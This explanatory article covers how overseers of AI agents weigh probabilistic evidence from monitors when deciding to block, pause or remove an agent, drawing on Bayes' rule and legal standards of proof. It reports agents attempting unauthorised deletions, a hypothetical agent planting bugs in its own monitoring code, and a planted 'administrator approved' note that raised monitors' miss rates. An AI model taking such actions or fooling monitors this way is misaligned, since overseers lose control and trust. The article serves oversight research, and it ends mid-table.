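# How AI overseers should act on probabilistic evidence that an agent has misbehaved

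## What does an overseer have to decide when an agent has probably misbehaved?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal, such as editing files, running commands, issuing refunds or changing records. Agents work faster than anyone can read, often with broad permissions, so the organisations that run them assign a watcher. This may be a person, a second AI model that checks the agent's activity (a monitor), or a platform's enforcement system. A watcher that can also act against the agent is an *overseer*. An overseer usually has evidence that makes misbehaviour more or less probable, but seldom proof, and must decide whether to ignore the matter, restrain the agent or penalise it.

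### One log, two readings

*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's account of the monitor for its coding agent, gives an example adapted from an internal incident log. A user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked up the jobs on a shared computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it.

The job may have been the user's own, and the agent may have found it from a loose description, as a helpful colleague would. Or the agent may have guessed at a job it had no permission to delete, and been about to destroy a stranger's work. The monitor sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool results so that neither a persuasive agent nor text planted by an attacker can sway the decision. As a result, if the user never typed the job's identifier, the monitor can't tell whether the agent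 looked it up or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation and designed the monitor to block the deletion anyway.

A fuller log would help, but it would not always be enough. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote fifty scenarios in which the operation and its arguments stay the same and only the evidence of authorisation changes. For instance, a refund is allowed while a delegation is active but forbidden once someone has revoked it. Three annotators with security experience labelled the 200 resulting contexts and disagreed on 14, even though they had the policy and the evidence.

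### The two errors

An agent is guilty, in the sense used here, if it did something it had no permission to do, regardless of motive, and innocent otherwise. An overseer can err by acting against an innocent agent or by sparing a guilty one. Jing and colleagues list lost money and leaked data among the harms of wrong approvals. Wrong refusals block legitimate work and can also drive tired users to switch off the guardrail or give the agent wider permissions, which leaves less protection than before.

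Reducing wrong approvals tends to increase wrong rejections, and vice versa. On 1,215 access requests, Jing and colleagues let a second reviewing model veto approvals by their most accurate one. The veto removed the only wrong approval but also rejected 171 lawful requests.

Monitors make mistakes. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that run on language models, defines the miss rate as the share of misbehaving samples that a monitor passes as benign. One minus the miss rate is the *detection rate*, the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of well-behaved runs that it flags. Both rates are measured on runs already known to be misbehaving or well-behaved, but the overseer has to judge whether a flagged run misbehaved. To do that, it also needs the *base rate*, the share of all runs that misbehave. Combining the three rates gives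 the overseer a *credence*, a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, that the flagged run misbehaved.

### From a flag to a probability

Suppose a coding agent misbehaves in 100 of 10,000 runs, a base rate of 1 percent. A monitor flags 90 percent of the runs with misbehavior and 1 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaved | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Behaved well | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
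| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The monitor catches nine in ten runs that misbehave and wrongly flags only one in a hundred that don't. Even so, 99 of its 189 flags are false and 90 are true, so the probability that a flagged run misbehaved is 90/189, or about 48 percent. The absence of a flag leaves much less doubt, since only 10 of the 9,811 unflagged runs misbehaved, about 0.1 percent.

The general formula is Bayes' rule. Write *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false alarm rate:

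$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.48$$

The calculation is easier in odds. Before the flag, the odds that the run misbehaved are 100 to 9,900, or 1:99. A flag is 90 times as probable if the run misbehaved as if it did not (90 percent against 1 percent). This ratio, *d/f*, is the flag's *likelihood ratio*. Multiplying 1:99 by 90 gives odds of 90:99, or 10:11, which is a probability of 10/21, the same 48 percent. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, provided it does not just repeat the flag in another form.

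Computer security researchers met this problem decades ago in intrusion detection, which uses software to watch a network for break-ins. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate limits the performance of such a system. The example supports this, since perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 48 percent to only 50, while halving the false alarm rate would raise it to about 65. The University of Texas at Austin's lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection*, use the same base rate and detection rate but assume 10 percent false alarms, which makes about 92 percent of alarms false. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive when offenders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

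The example's rates are roughly realistic for a good monitor. Claude Code's monitor works in two stages. In Anthropic's tests, the fast first stage missed 6.6 percent of a set of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions and blocked 8.5 percent of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls (single commands or requests that the agent issues). A slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent. This increased the likelihood ratio of a flag from about 11 to about 207. At a base rate of 1 percent, the probability of guilt would be about 10 percent after a flag from the first stage alone and about 68 percent after a flag that survived both. These figures are loose because the two error rates come from different datasets and 52 actions is a small sample, but they show that rechecking flagged cases can make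 a flag much stronger evidence.

People do not necessarily catch dangerous actions better than an automated monitor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. However, the company was studying its own product, and the testers were not guarding their own code.

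The base rate of misbehavior is harder to learn than either error rate, because counting the misbehaving runs requires knowing which ones they are. The probability that a flagged run misbehaved also depends heavily on it. In the example, that probability is about 8 percent if one run in 1,000 misbehaves, but below 1 percent if one in 10,000 does.

An overseer also needs to know what unit a false-alarm rate applies to. Anthropic's published rate of 0.4 percent is per tool call. If the errors were independent, a session with a hundred checked calls would contain at least one false alarm about a third of the time, so an overseer who condemned whole sessions on a single flag would wrongly condemn far more of them than the published figure suggests.

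The 48 percent also combines two kinds of evidence. The base rate is *merely statistical* evidence, meaning that it depends only on the group the run belongs to and not on anything this run did. The flag responds to what this run did, although its weight comes from the monitor's record on other runs.

### Restraint, sanction and blame

Whether a 48 percent probability of misbehavior is enough to act on depends on the response the overseer is considering. Blocking a command, expelling an agent and resenting it require different evidence.

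*Restraint* is a protective and usually reversible step, such as blocking an action or pausing or quarantining an agent, that does not treat the agent as guilty. When the Claude Code monitor blocks a command, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, a human decides what happens next, or the process ends if no human is available. A single false alarm therefore usually causes one retry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that pauses a long session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

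A pause like that stops one *instance*, a single running copy. After unwanted behaviour in limited use, OpenAI also paused internal access to the *model*, the trained weights that many copies share. It restored limited access after testing new safeguards. Restricting a model affects every copy, including those that did not misbehave.

To restrain an agent, an overseer needs evidence that the action is dangerous or unauthorised, but does not need to know why the agent attempted it. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and blocking is a suitable response to each: the agent is overeager and goes further than the user would approve; it makes an honest mistake about what the action will affect; an attacker has hijacked it with planted instructions (a *prompt injection*); or it is pursuing a goal of its own.

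A monitor may block an operation without having judged it. In one set-up that Jing and colleagues tested, the smaller of two reviewing models failed to produce a usable decision on 117 to 124 of 160 inputs because its output broke the required format. Each failure stopped the operation, so a simple count of prevented actions would count it as a denial. An overseer who later held those blocks against the agent would be punishing it for the reviewing model's formatting errors.

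An overseer also has to restrain an agent in time. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviews interactions within 30 minutes of completion, according to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand. By then the overseer can contain the damage and restrain the next run, but it cannot block the original act.

A *sanction* is a disadvantage that the overseer imposes on an agent because it has concluded that the agent misbehaved, such as removal, loss of standing or a penalty in training. An overseer may suspend an agent's credentials as a restraint while it checks the log, or as a sanction because it has concluded that the agent broke a rule. If the agent later proves innocent, the restraint may still have been reasonable given the evidence at the time, but the sanction rested on a false finding. A sanction therefore requires evidence that the specific agent committed the specific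 act.

The overseer usually also needs to know something about the cause, because the cause determines which remedy will work. *Why did my model do that*, a post on diagnosing such incidents, describes a hypothetical developer who catches its coding agent putting a bug into the code that monitors the agent. This looks like scheming, but the agent could be confused or mistaken, and each cause needs a different fix. One reason, given in *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, is that a model deliberately subverting its overseer will get round a simple text filter, so the developer then needs sturdier and more expensive measures.

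*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) builds the distinction into a set of rules for agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, with graduated sanctions for bad conduct and a separate procedure for agents that have merely broken down. Johnson notes that many AI agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may be unaware that it was sanctioned in an earlier round, and the system has to enforce the sanction by restricting the agent's access. Johnson's simulation never triggered any of the sanctions, so how well they work is unknown.

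*Blame* is holding an agent responsible for a wrong, and it includes attitudes such as resentment as well as any sanction. Whether an agent is to blame depends on what caused its act. If a planted instruction hijacked the agent that tried to delete the wrong job, the attempt was just as unauthorised, but whoever planted the instruction is to blame. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on how to investigate such cases, argues that concerning behaviour alone does not establish misalignment, since confusion can produce the same act, and looks for ways to find out whether the agent acted with malign intent.

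Motive can stay in dispute when the act is plain. In one incident at OpenAI, an agent received the prompt "What is the time" hundreds of times and began to reply with orders to delete a folder of access keys. The OpenAI post *How we monitor internal coding agents* drew comments on it. OpenAI had put the replies down to extreme confusion; one reader thought the agent was trying to make the prompts stop; another objected that deleting the folder would hardly have stopped them. (One may also doubt that a language model is a fit object of resentment at all. That doubt concerns what kind of thing the agent is, and no log will settle it.)

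### Two answers

Suppose the overseer puts the probability that the flagged run involved misbehaviour at 48 percent and can learn nothing more before deciding. Under a *threshold rule*, it acts once its credence in misbehaviour passes a set level, which depends on how bad it would be to act against an innocent agent or to let misbehaviour pass. The 48 percent may be ample for a block that only forces one retry, but far too little for permanent removal. Another answer is the *knowledge requirement*, the view that blame or a guilty verdict is proper only if the accuser knows that the accused did wrong. On that view, the overseer might not be entitled to blame the agent even if a better monitor raised the figure to 98 percent, because a high probability can fall short of knowledge. The requirement does not forbid restraint, so an overseer who accepts it can pause the agent at 48 percent as readily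 as one who follows a threshold rule.

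## How probable must misbehaviour be before the overseer acts?

An overseer can set the probability threshold for acting by using decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The threshold depends on the losses from two errors: acting against an innocent agent and failing to act against one that misbehaved. For each option, the overseer multiplies the loss from every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The total is the option's *expected loss*, and the overseer picks the option with the lowest total.

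### Deriving the threshold

Let *p* be the overseer's credence that the agent misbehaved. Suppose that sanctioning an innocent agent costs *a*, sparing a guilty one costs *b*, and a correct decision costs nothing. An overseer who sanctions is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*. An overseer who spares the agent is wrong with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pb*. Sanctioning is cheaper when

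$$(1-p)\,a < p\,b \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

The threshold for a sanction depends only on how bad a wrongful sanction is relative to a wrongful reprieve. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a wrongful sanction is ten times as bad, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 0.91. The same formula applies to blocking an action. If failing to impose a needed block is 20 times as bad as imposing an unnecessary one, the block is worth imposing above a probability of 1/21, or about 0.05. If an alarm means a 48 percent probability of misbehaviour, the overseer would therefore impose the block. It would not sanction the agent at either ratio, though it would fall just short of the threshold if the two errors were equally bad.

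In terms of odds, the overseer should act when *p*/(1 − *p*) exceeds *a*/*b*. At a base rate of 1 percent, the odds of innocence are 99 to 1, so a sanction with *a*/*b* = 10 needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 990. A flag that passed both stages of Claude Code's monitor had a ratio of about 207, which is far too low. The less harmful block needs a ratio of only about 5, so a flag from the first stage alone, with a ratio of about 11, is enough to justify it.

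Correct decisions can have costs too. Removing a guilty agent may still mean losing a useful worker. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, derives the general threshold for a judge, with a value *U* for each of the four possible outcomes:

$$p > \frac{U(\text{innocent, spared}) - U(\text{innocent, sanctioned})}{\big[U(\text{innocent, spared}) - U(\text{innocent, sanctioned})\big] + \big[U(\text{guilty, sanctioned}) - U(\text{guilty, spared})\big]}$$

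The threshold is still *a*/(*a* + *b*), provided that *a* and *b* are differences. Here *a* is how much worse it is to sanction an innocent agent than to spare it, and *b* is how much worse it is to spare a guilty agent than to sanction it. If sparing a guilty agent does 20 units of harm and removing it does 5 through lost work, *b* is 15 rather than 20, so the threshold is higher.

The overseer needs no probability threshold in two extreme cases. If removing even a guilty agent does more harm than leaving it alone, no probability justifies removal. If an unnecessary pause did no harm, the overseer should pause every agent it had the slightest doubt about.

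### The rule in court

The formula comes from law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) traces the use of decision theory for standards of proof to articles by the legal scholars John Kaplan, in 1968, and Alan Cullison, in 1969. Kaplan wrote *Di* for the disutility of convicting an innocent person and *Dg* for the disutility of acquitting a guilty one. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, a jury in his model convicts when the probability of guilt exceeds 1/(1 + *Dg*/*Di*), which equals *a*/(*a* + *b*) when *a* is *Di* and *b* is *Dg*.

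On this reading, courts already use different thresholds because some errors are worse than others. In most civil cases the plaintiff must show that a claim is more probable than not, a threshold of 0.5, which makes sense if wrongly holding someone liable is about as bad as wrongly letting them off. "Clear and convincing evidence", a standard for weightier civil matters such as committing someone to hospital, might correspond to 0.75 or 0.8. For proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, legal probabilists suggest figures such as 0.9 or 0.95. The MIT notes give a reason for the gap between civil and criminal cases. Somebody has to bear the loss after an accident, so a court that refuses to award damages leaves that loss with the plaintiff, whereas a criminal court that is unsure can punish nobody.

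The 10/11 figure is based on the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions also depends on how many of the accused are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent. A threshold of 0.91 therefore need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction.

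The monitor from the earlier example, which catches 90 percent of misbehaving runs and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, illustrates this. Suppose the overseer applies the 0.91 threshold to 10,000 runs:

- If half of the runs misbehave, it wrongly spares 500 and wrongly sanctions 50, which happens to be ten to one.
- If a fifth misbehave, it wrongly spares 200 and wrongly sanctions 80.
- If 1 percent misbehave, no flag reaches the threshold, so it sanctions nobody and spares all 100 guilty runs.

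A better monitor can even reverse the ratio. With 99 percent detection and a fifth of the runs misbehaving, the overseer would wrongly spare 20 and wrongly sanction 80. DeKay concludes that probability thresholds are sound and that the mistake is wanting a particular ratio of errors. Kaplow makes a similar point about medicine in *Burden of Proof*. A doctor chooses a treatment by weighing what it would do for the patient if ill and if well, not by asking how many sick patients should go untreated for each healthy one who suffers side effects.

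Kaplan thought that in a rational system the threshold for conviction would vary with the crime and even with the defendant. Ligertwood, in *The Uncertainty of Proof* (1976), objects with the example of a man on trial for burglary during a spate of burglaries. If he committed them all, acquitting him would do great harm. If he is innocent, a jury might still think a conviction would do him little harm, since he is out of work, has no family to support and already has a bad reputation. The formula would then let the jury convict him on slight evidence, which the law has never allowed.

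An overseer could make the same mistake with an agent that has a poor record. The record may reasonably raise the probability of guilt, but if the overseer also decides that wronging such an agent matters less, the record counts twice because it lowers the threshold too. One way to prevent this is to set a threshold in advance for each class of action, such as deleting files or sending money, and judge only the probability in each case. But Ligertwood's survey shows that a standard that varies from case to case can also work, since Australian civil courts have long required stronger proof when the allegation or its consequences are grave.

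### Tribe's attack on numerical standards

The constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe is the best-known critic of this approach. In *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe (1971) imagines a juror who believes there is a one-in-twenty chance that the defendant is innocent and votes to convict anyway. Tribe suspects that there is something immoral in this, but his argument is that a criminal trial also expresses a community's values, and that a court damages those values if it states how much doubt it has and still punishes. People might learn to take the sacrifice of the innocent lightly, and might feel less safe from wrongful conviction themselves. He also worries that jurors who have to put a figure on guilt early in the trial can no longer meaningfully presume innocence.

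Probabilists reply that the risk of a mistaken conviction exists whether or not anybody states it. Courts openly accept that proof beyond reasonable doubt falls short of absolute certainty, so some convictions will be mistaken under any wording. Tribe also objects that figures turn jurors into machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that numerical thresholds can vary with what is at stake and would not intimidate numerate jurors. In *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (2020), Pi, Parisi and Luppi go further and urge courts to tell jurors the percentage. A more modest option is to keep the numbers out of the courtroom and use them only to think about how strict a standard should be.

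Much of Tribe's argument does not apply to AI oversight. He limited it to criminal trials, and perhaps to serious ones, whereas pausing a coding agent expresses very little about a community's values. An automated overseer also cannot leave its standard unstated, as a jury can, because software that acts on a score has a cutoff somewhere in its code, whether or not anyone chose it carefully.

One of Tribe's lesser points applies better to AI overseers. It is much easier to put a number on whether something happened and who did it than on intent, so a jury shown an impressive figure may neglect intent. An overseer makes the same mistake if it is 98 percent sure that an agent deleted the wrong job and reads that figure as the probability of malice.

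### Adding the option to pause

So far the overseer has had two options, but in practice it can often pause the agent instead. Pausing does less harm than removal if the agent is innocent, and it limits the damage if the agent is guilty. The losses below are invented, but their ordering is realistic. The last column uses 10/21, the exact probability behind the 48 percent alarm.

| Act | Cost if innocent | Cost if guilty | Expected cost | At 48 percent |
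|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 100 | 100*p* | 47.6 |
| Pause | 2 | 10 | 2 + 8*p* | 5.8 |
| Remove | 60 | 0 | 60 − 60*p* | 31.4 |

The overseer should pause when the probability of misbehaviour, *p*, is between about 2.2 and 85.3 percent. Pausing is better than doing nothing when 2 + 8*p* is less than 100*p*, which happens when *p* is above 2/92. Removal is better than pausing when 60 − 60*p* is less than 2 + 8*p*, which happens when *p* is above 58/68.

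If the overseer cannot pause the agent, it can only remove it or do nothing, and the threshold for removal is 60/(60 + 100), or 37.5 percent. It therefore removes the agent on the 48 percent alarm, although the agent is more likely than not to be innocent. An overseer that can pause the agent does so instead, with less than a fifth of the expected loss. The evidence and the losses from the two errors are the same in both cases. An overseer that removes agents at 40 or 50 percent may therefore have a sound threshold but no way to pause them.

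Günther rules out the first of these results for a judge. He argues that a false finding of guilt is always worse than a false acquittal, because it not only fails to do justice but also punishes someone who doesn't deserve it. The probability needed to find someone guilty must therefore be above one half. An overseer who agrees can still remove the agent at 48 percent to restrain it, but not to punish it.

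The obvious objection is that nobody knows how bad each kind of mistake would be. *Laurence Tribe* (2011), a blog post on the mathematics of trials, reports that Tribe opened his discussion of Kaplan's model with this objection, asking how a juror is to put a number on regret for a wrongful robbery conviction.

The overseer can often choose an action without precise estimates of the harm each mistake would do. When the probability of misbehaviour is 48 percent, removing the agent is better than pausing it only if the harm of removing an innocent agent is below about 11, and the estimate in the table is 60. Doing nothing is better than pausing only if the harm of sparing a guilty agent is below about 12, and the estimate in the table is 100. Pausing would therefore remain the best choice even if either estimate were several times too high. The estimates matter far more near 85 percent, the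 threshold for removal. Halving the estimated harm of a wrongful removal to 30 lowers that threshold to about 74 percent, and doubling it to 120 raises the threshold to about 92 percent.

Any threshold for banning agents implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, even if the overseer never states it. An overseer that bans agents once misbehaviour is 80 percent likely is treating a wrongful ban as four times as bad as failing to ban an agent that misbehaved.

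Günther tries to use existing penalties to estimate how much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal. If every three years in prison count as one unit of severity, a thirty-year sentence for murder makes a false conviction ten times as bad, which gives the familiar threshold of 0.91. The Dutch maximum for theft, four years and a fine, gives about 0.57. He offers this only as a proof of concept, because the unit and the assumption that severity increases linearly are both arbitrary. The method also requires a settled scale of penalties, which does not exist for AI agents.

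Tribe also raised a subtler problem. Convicting an innocent person may seem less dreadful when the evidence against them was strong, so the severity of an error could depend on the probability of guilt, and there might then be several thresholds. DeKay checked the case where severity changes linearly with that probability. The expected gain from convicting is then a quadratic that is negative at *p* = 0 and positive at *p* = 1, so it crosses zero only once between them and there is still a single threshold.

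### What a further check is worth

An overseer can also look for more evidence before it decides. Suppose a check would show for certain whether the agent misbehaved. The overseer would then remove a guilty agent and leave an innocent one alone, and both outcomes have a loss of 0 in the table. Without the check, its best option at a 48 percent probability of misbehaviour is to pause, with an expected loss of 5.8. The check is therefore worth at most 5.8.

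This figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the answer arrives before any damage is done and before a pause can cause any loss. Without the option to pause, the same check would be worth up to 31.4, so an overseer who cannot pause should be willing to put much more effort into investigation. For a run that the monitor did not flag, where the probability of misbehaviour is about 0.1 percent, a perfect check is worth only about 0.1. When pausing is an option, the check is worth the most, about 8.8, at a probability of 85.3 percent, where the overseer is indifferent between pausing and removing.

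Real checks are imperfect, and an imperfect check has value only if its result could change what the overseer does. A reviewer might confirm 80 percent of true alarms and wrongly confirm 20 percent of false ones, with errors independent of the monitor's. Starting from 48 percent, a confirmation raises the probability to 78 percent and a dismissal lowers it to 19 percent. The overseer pauses in both cases, so the review is informative but has no value. If the reviewer's rates were 90 and 10 percent, a confirmation would raise the probability to 89 percent, which is enough for removal, so the review would be worth about 1.2.

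### Fixing the miss rate instead

All of this requires a base rate and an estimate of how bad each kind of error is. The overseer can do without both by deciding what share of misbehaving actions it will tolerate missing, then looking for the rule that stays within that limit while blocking as few harmless actions as possible.

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem in 1933 with the likelihood ratio test, which accepts a hypothesis when the likelihood ratio exceeds a critical value. Kaplow (2024) observes that such tests are familiar in medicine, business and government but have received only modest attention in law. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the result to monitors that check an agent's actions before they take effect. Given the same information, no rule or combination of rules can produce fewer false blocks than a likelihood ratio test with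 the same miss rate.

Blocking on a kind of evidence reduces misses but adds some false blocks. The likelihood ratio measures how much blocking on that evidence reduces misses for each false block added, so the overseer starts with the highest ratio and works down until it reaches the tolerated miss rate. If always blocking on the next kind of evidence would push the miss rate below that level, the overseer blocks on it only some of the time, at random.

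Under the cost rule, the overseer also acts above a certain likelihood ratio, so the two approaches differ only in where they put the cutoff, but that difference can be large. The monitor in the running example misses 10 percent of misbehaving runs. An overseer who tolerates missing 10 percent blocks only the flagged runs. One who tolerates missing only 5 percent must also block half of the unflagged runs, chosen at random if there is no further evidence to separate them. In 10,000 runs, that catches 5 more misbehaving runs and blocks about 4,900 more harmless ones. Under the cost rule, the overseer would leave the unflagged runs alone, because their 0.1 percent probability of misbehaviour is far below even the 5 percent threshold for a block that does little harm.

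Fixing the miss rate suits an overseer that has no estimate of the base rate, or that faces a harm so grave that it must keep misses below some limit however many harmless runs it blocks. The weakness of this rule is that it blocks the same share of harmless runs whether one run in 100 misbehaves or one in 10,000.

### Scores that are not probabilities

Monitors usually produce a score, but a score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 percent probability of misbehaviour. Scores are *calibrated* if they match how often the agent misbehaved, so that nine in ten runs with a score of 0.9 involved misbehaviour. If only three in ten did, an overseer that uses the raw score as the probability in the three-act table will remove agents it should have paused.

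The simplest remedy is to replace the score with the frequency of misbehaviour among past runs that received the same score. This requires past runs with known outcomes and a base rate of misbehaviour that has stayed roughly the same. Small errors may not matter, since the recommended action in the table is to pause for any true probability between 2.2 and 85.3 percent.

The fixed-miss-rate rule requires less of the score. If higher scores go with higher likelihood ratios, a cutoff on the score is equivalent to a cutoff on the ratio. Ray sets the cutoff by *conformal calibration*. The overseer collects actions known to be violations, scores them, and chooses a cutoff that at most the tolerated share of them score below, with an adjustment for sample size. If future violations resemble the collected ones, the average miss rate stays within the limit, however badly calibrated the scores are.

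The guaranteed limit on missed violations can be useless, because a monitor can meet it by blocking everything. Ray scored 23 monitors on 97 legitimate instructions and 35 attack goals from AgentDojo, a set of security tests for agents. With a tolerated miss rate of 5 percent, the procedure set all 23 monitors to block everything. The small sample must explain much of this result. Under the usual conformal formula, *n* known violations cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1), so a 5 percent limit needs at least 19 violations, but Ray calibrated on only half of the 35 attack goals. With a 10 percent limit, one of the better monitors, Google's small Gemma-2-9B model, missed 1 percent of the attacks but blocked 78 percent of the legitimate instructions. The monitors were given the instructions without the surrounding context, so these rates are a poor guide to a deployed system. However,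 any overseer whose agents rarely misbehave will have difficulty collecting enough confirmed violations.

An attacker can also make past violations a poor guide to future ones. Ray added a short note to the text that the monitors read, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. At a fixed cutoff of 0.5, the miss rates of 8 out of 11 monitors rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. A cutoff calibrated on ordinary violations offers no protection against someone who writes text for the monitor to read. Ray proposes aiming for a lower miss rate from the start, reduced by the largest increase an attacker could cause, but this works only if the overseer has a reliable upper limit on that increase.

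### Errors over many steps

A miss rate that looks small for one action can be large for a long task. Suppose a monitor misses a share *β* of violations, independently at each step. If an agent attempts a violation at each of *H* steps, the probability that at least one gets through is

$$1-(1-\beta)^H$$

With a miss rate *β* of 5 percent and 20 attempted violations, the chance that at least one gets past the monitor is about 64 percent. If only a share *q* of the steps are violations, *qβ* replaces *β* in the calculation. An agent that violates the rules on 1 percent of its steps would get at least one violation past the same monitor in about 5 percent of hundred-step tasks. False alarms build up in the same way.

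To keep the risk for a whole task of *H* steps below *δ*, the overseer can allow each step a miss rate of *δ*/*H*. This works even if the errors are not independent, but it can require many known violations. A 5 percent limit over 20 steps allows a miss rate of 0.25 percent per step, and certifying that rate with the conformal formula requires at least 399 known violations. Ray shows that calibrating on complete tasks removes the factor of *H*, though the overseer then needs a collection of complete tasks.

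These formulas also assume that a block doesn't affect what the agent tries next. Ray describes two systems whose monitors have identical error rates and whose agents behave identically when nothing blocks them. After a first block, one agent stops and the other attempts a new violation. The overseer could not determine which system it has from unblocked runs, however many it observed.

To account for this in the threshold, let *Γ* be the extra loss the overseer expects later if it blocks the action now instead of allowing it. The overseer should then block when *pb* − (1 − *p*)*a* is at least *Γ*. If *Γ* is zero, this is the original threshold. For the block with *a* = 1 and *b* = 20, a *Γ* of 4 raises the threshold from about 5 percent to about 24 percent. If a block tends to end an attack, *Γ* is negative and the threshold falls.

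Ray also ran a small agent through 949 tasks with and without a monitor. Without a monitor, attacks succeeded in 45 tasks. A strict monitor that blocked 78 percent of the agent's calls cut this to 4, but the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25 to 18 percent. A lenient monitor that blocked 12 percent of calls hardly affected the agent's work, but 30 attacks still succeeded, a drop that could be due to chance. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient monitor and 22 succeeded only with it. Some of those differences may be random variation between runs, but Ray takes them as evidence that blocking changed what the agent did next. If so, an overseer has to measure its error rates with blocking switched on.

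## What does a false accusation against an AI agent cost?

In the threshold *a*/(*a* + *b*), *a* is how much worse it is to sanction an innocent agent than to leave it alone. To estimate *a* realistically, an overseer has to add up the losses to the user whose task stops, the operator who loses a service, the overseer itself, whose alarms people stop believing, those who rely on the agent's work, and possibly the agent. Some of these losses are reversible, and some grow quickly when one mistaken rule governs thousands of copies of the agent.

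### The user, the operator and the overseer

A user loses time when an overseer stops their agent. If the overseer pauses the session and keeps its state, the work can resume and the user loses nothing else. The delay is minor for an overnight coding job but serious for a payment due at midnight. If the platform also suspends the user's own account, the harm begins to resemble what automated accusations do to people.

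The business that runs the agent (the operator) loses the service the agent provided. Lifting a suspension restores the service, but customers who left in the meantime may not return. Even removal is largely reversible if the operator has kept the agent's weights, memory and permissions, but deleting a specially trained model without a backup is not. A training penalty is also hard to reverse, because it changes the weights and may teach the agent to avoid innocent behaviour.

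A rule that wrongly flags a harmless action will flag it in every copy of an agent that performs it. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies, and the overseer wrongly suspends each with a probability of 1 percent a day. If the errors are independent, about ten copies stop on a typical day and the other 990 can take over their work. If all the copies share the same error, none stop on most days, but about one day in 100 they all stop and the whole service goes down. Both cases average ten wrongful suspensions a day, so estimating *a* for one agent at a time leaves out the harm from the outage.

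A false accusation makes the overseer less credible. More than half of the flags in the running example are false, and people who stop believing flags will ignore the next true one. The overseer can regain trust with a run of correct flags, but that takes a long time when misbehaviour is rare.

Overseers may also underestimate these harms. The psychology article *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped* describes how communities limit blame by expecting accusers to produce evidence. They expect less evidence when the accused has low status or belongs to an out-group, when the accuser is anonymous or has high status, and when the exchange happens online. The article is about blame between people, but most of these conditions also hold when a platform's enforcement system accuses an AI agent.

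An automated overseer might have a similar bias. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Xie and colleagues that used trust games, in which players decide how much money to entrust to a partner. Most language-model agents sent less to AI partners than to human ones. This is only weak evidence about how a model would judge an accused agent.

### Agents that undo correct work

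An agent's response to a false accusation can also do damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with CAVE-Bench, which has 365 tasks in coding, web services, social media, files, software deployment and financial transactions. The agent does the work itself in 193 of the tasks and inherits finished work, with supporting records, in the rest. In every scored run, the work is verified as correct before the agent is accused.

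The agent then receives a complaint that wrongly blames its work for a problem and doesn't suggest a fix. In one task, a teammate complains that the agent's firewall rule is shutting out a business partner, when the rule is correctly blocking addresses linked to attacks with stolen passwords. The workspace contains the reasons for the rule, but in every task the evidence that would refute the complaint is somewhere the agent cannot look. The right response is to leave the work unchanged and ask for that evidence.

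Mao and colleagues measure harm by replaying a fixed set of later events on whatever the agent left behind and calculating the share that fail. In a billing task, the replay splits 17 sums of money, and each split must add up to the exact total. An agent that broke only the five unequal splits would score 5/17.

The experiment covered 14 models running in Claude Code. The share of runs with damage ranged from 12.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06 percent for MiniMax-M2.7. The table groups the damaging runs by what else the agent did. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether the agent had accepted blame and whether it had used the evidence. In 60 audited runs, it agreed with experts 85 percent of the time on the first question and 88 percent on the second.

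| Model | Runs with damage | Used the evidence in its favour | Accepted blame without fully using the evidence | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% | 11.5% | 4.2% | 3.9% |
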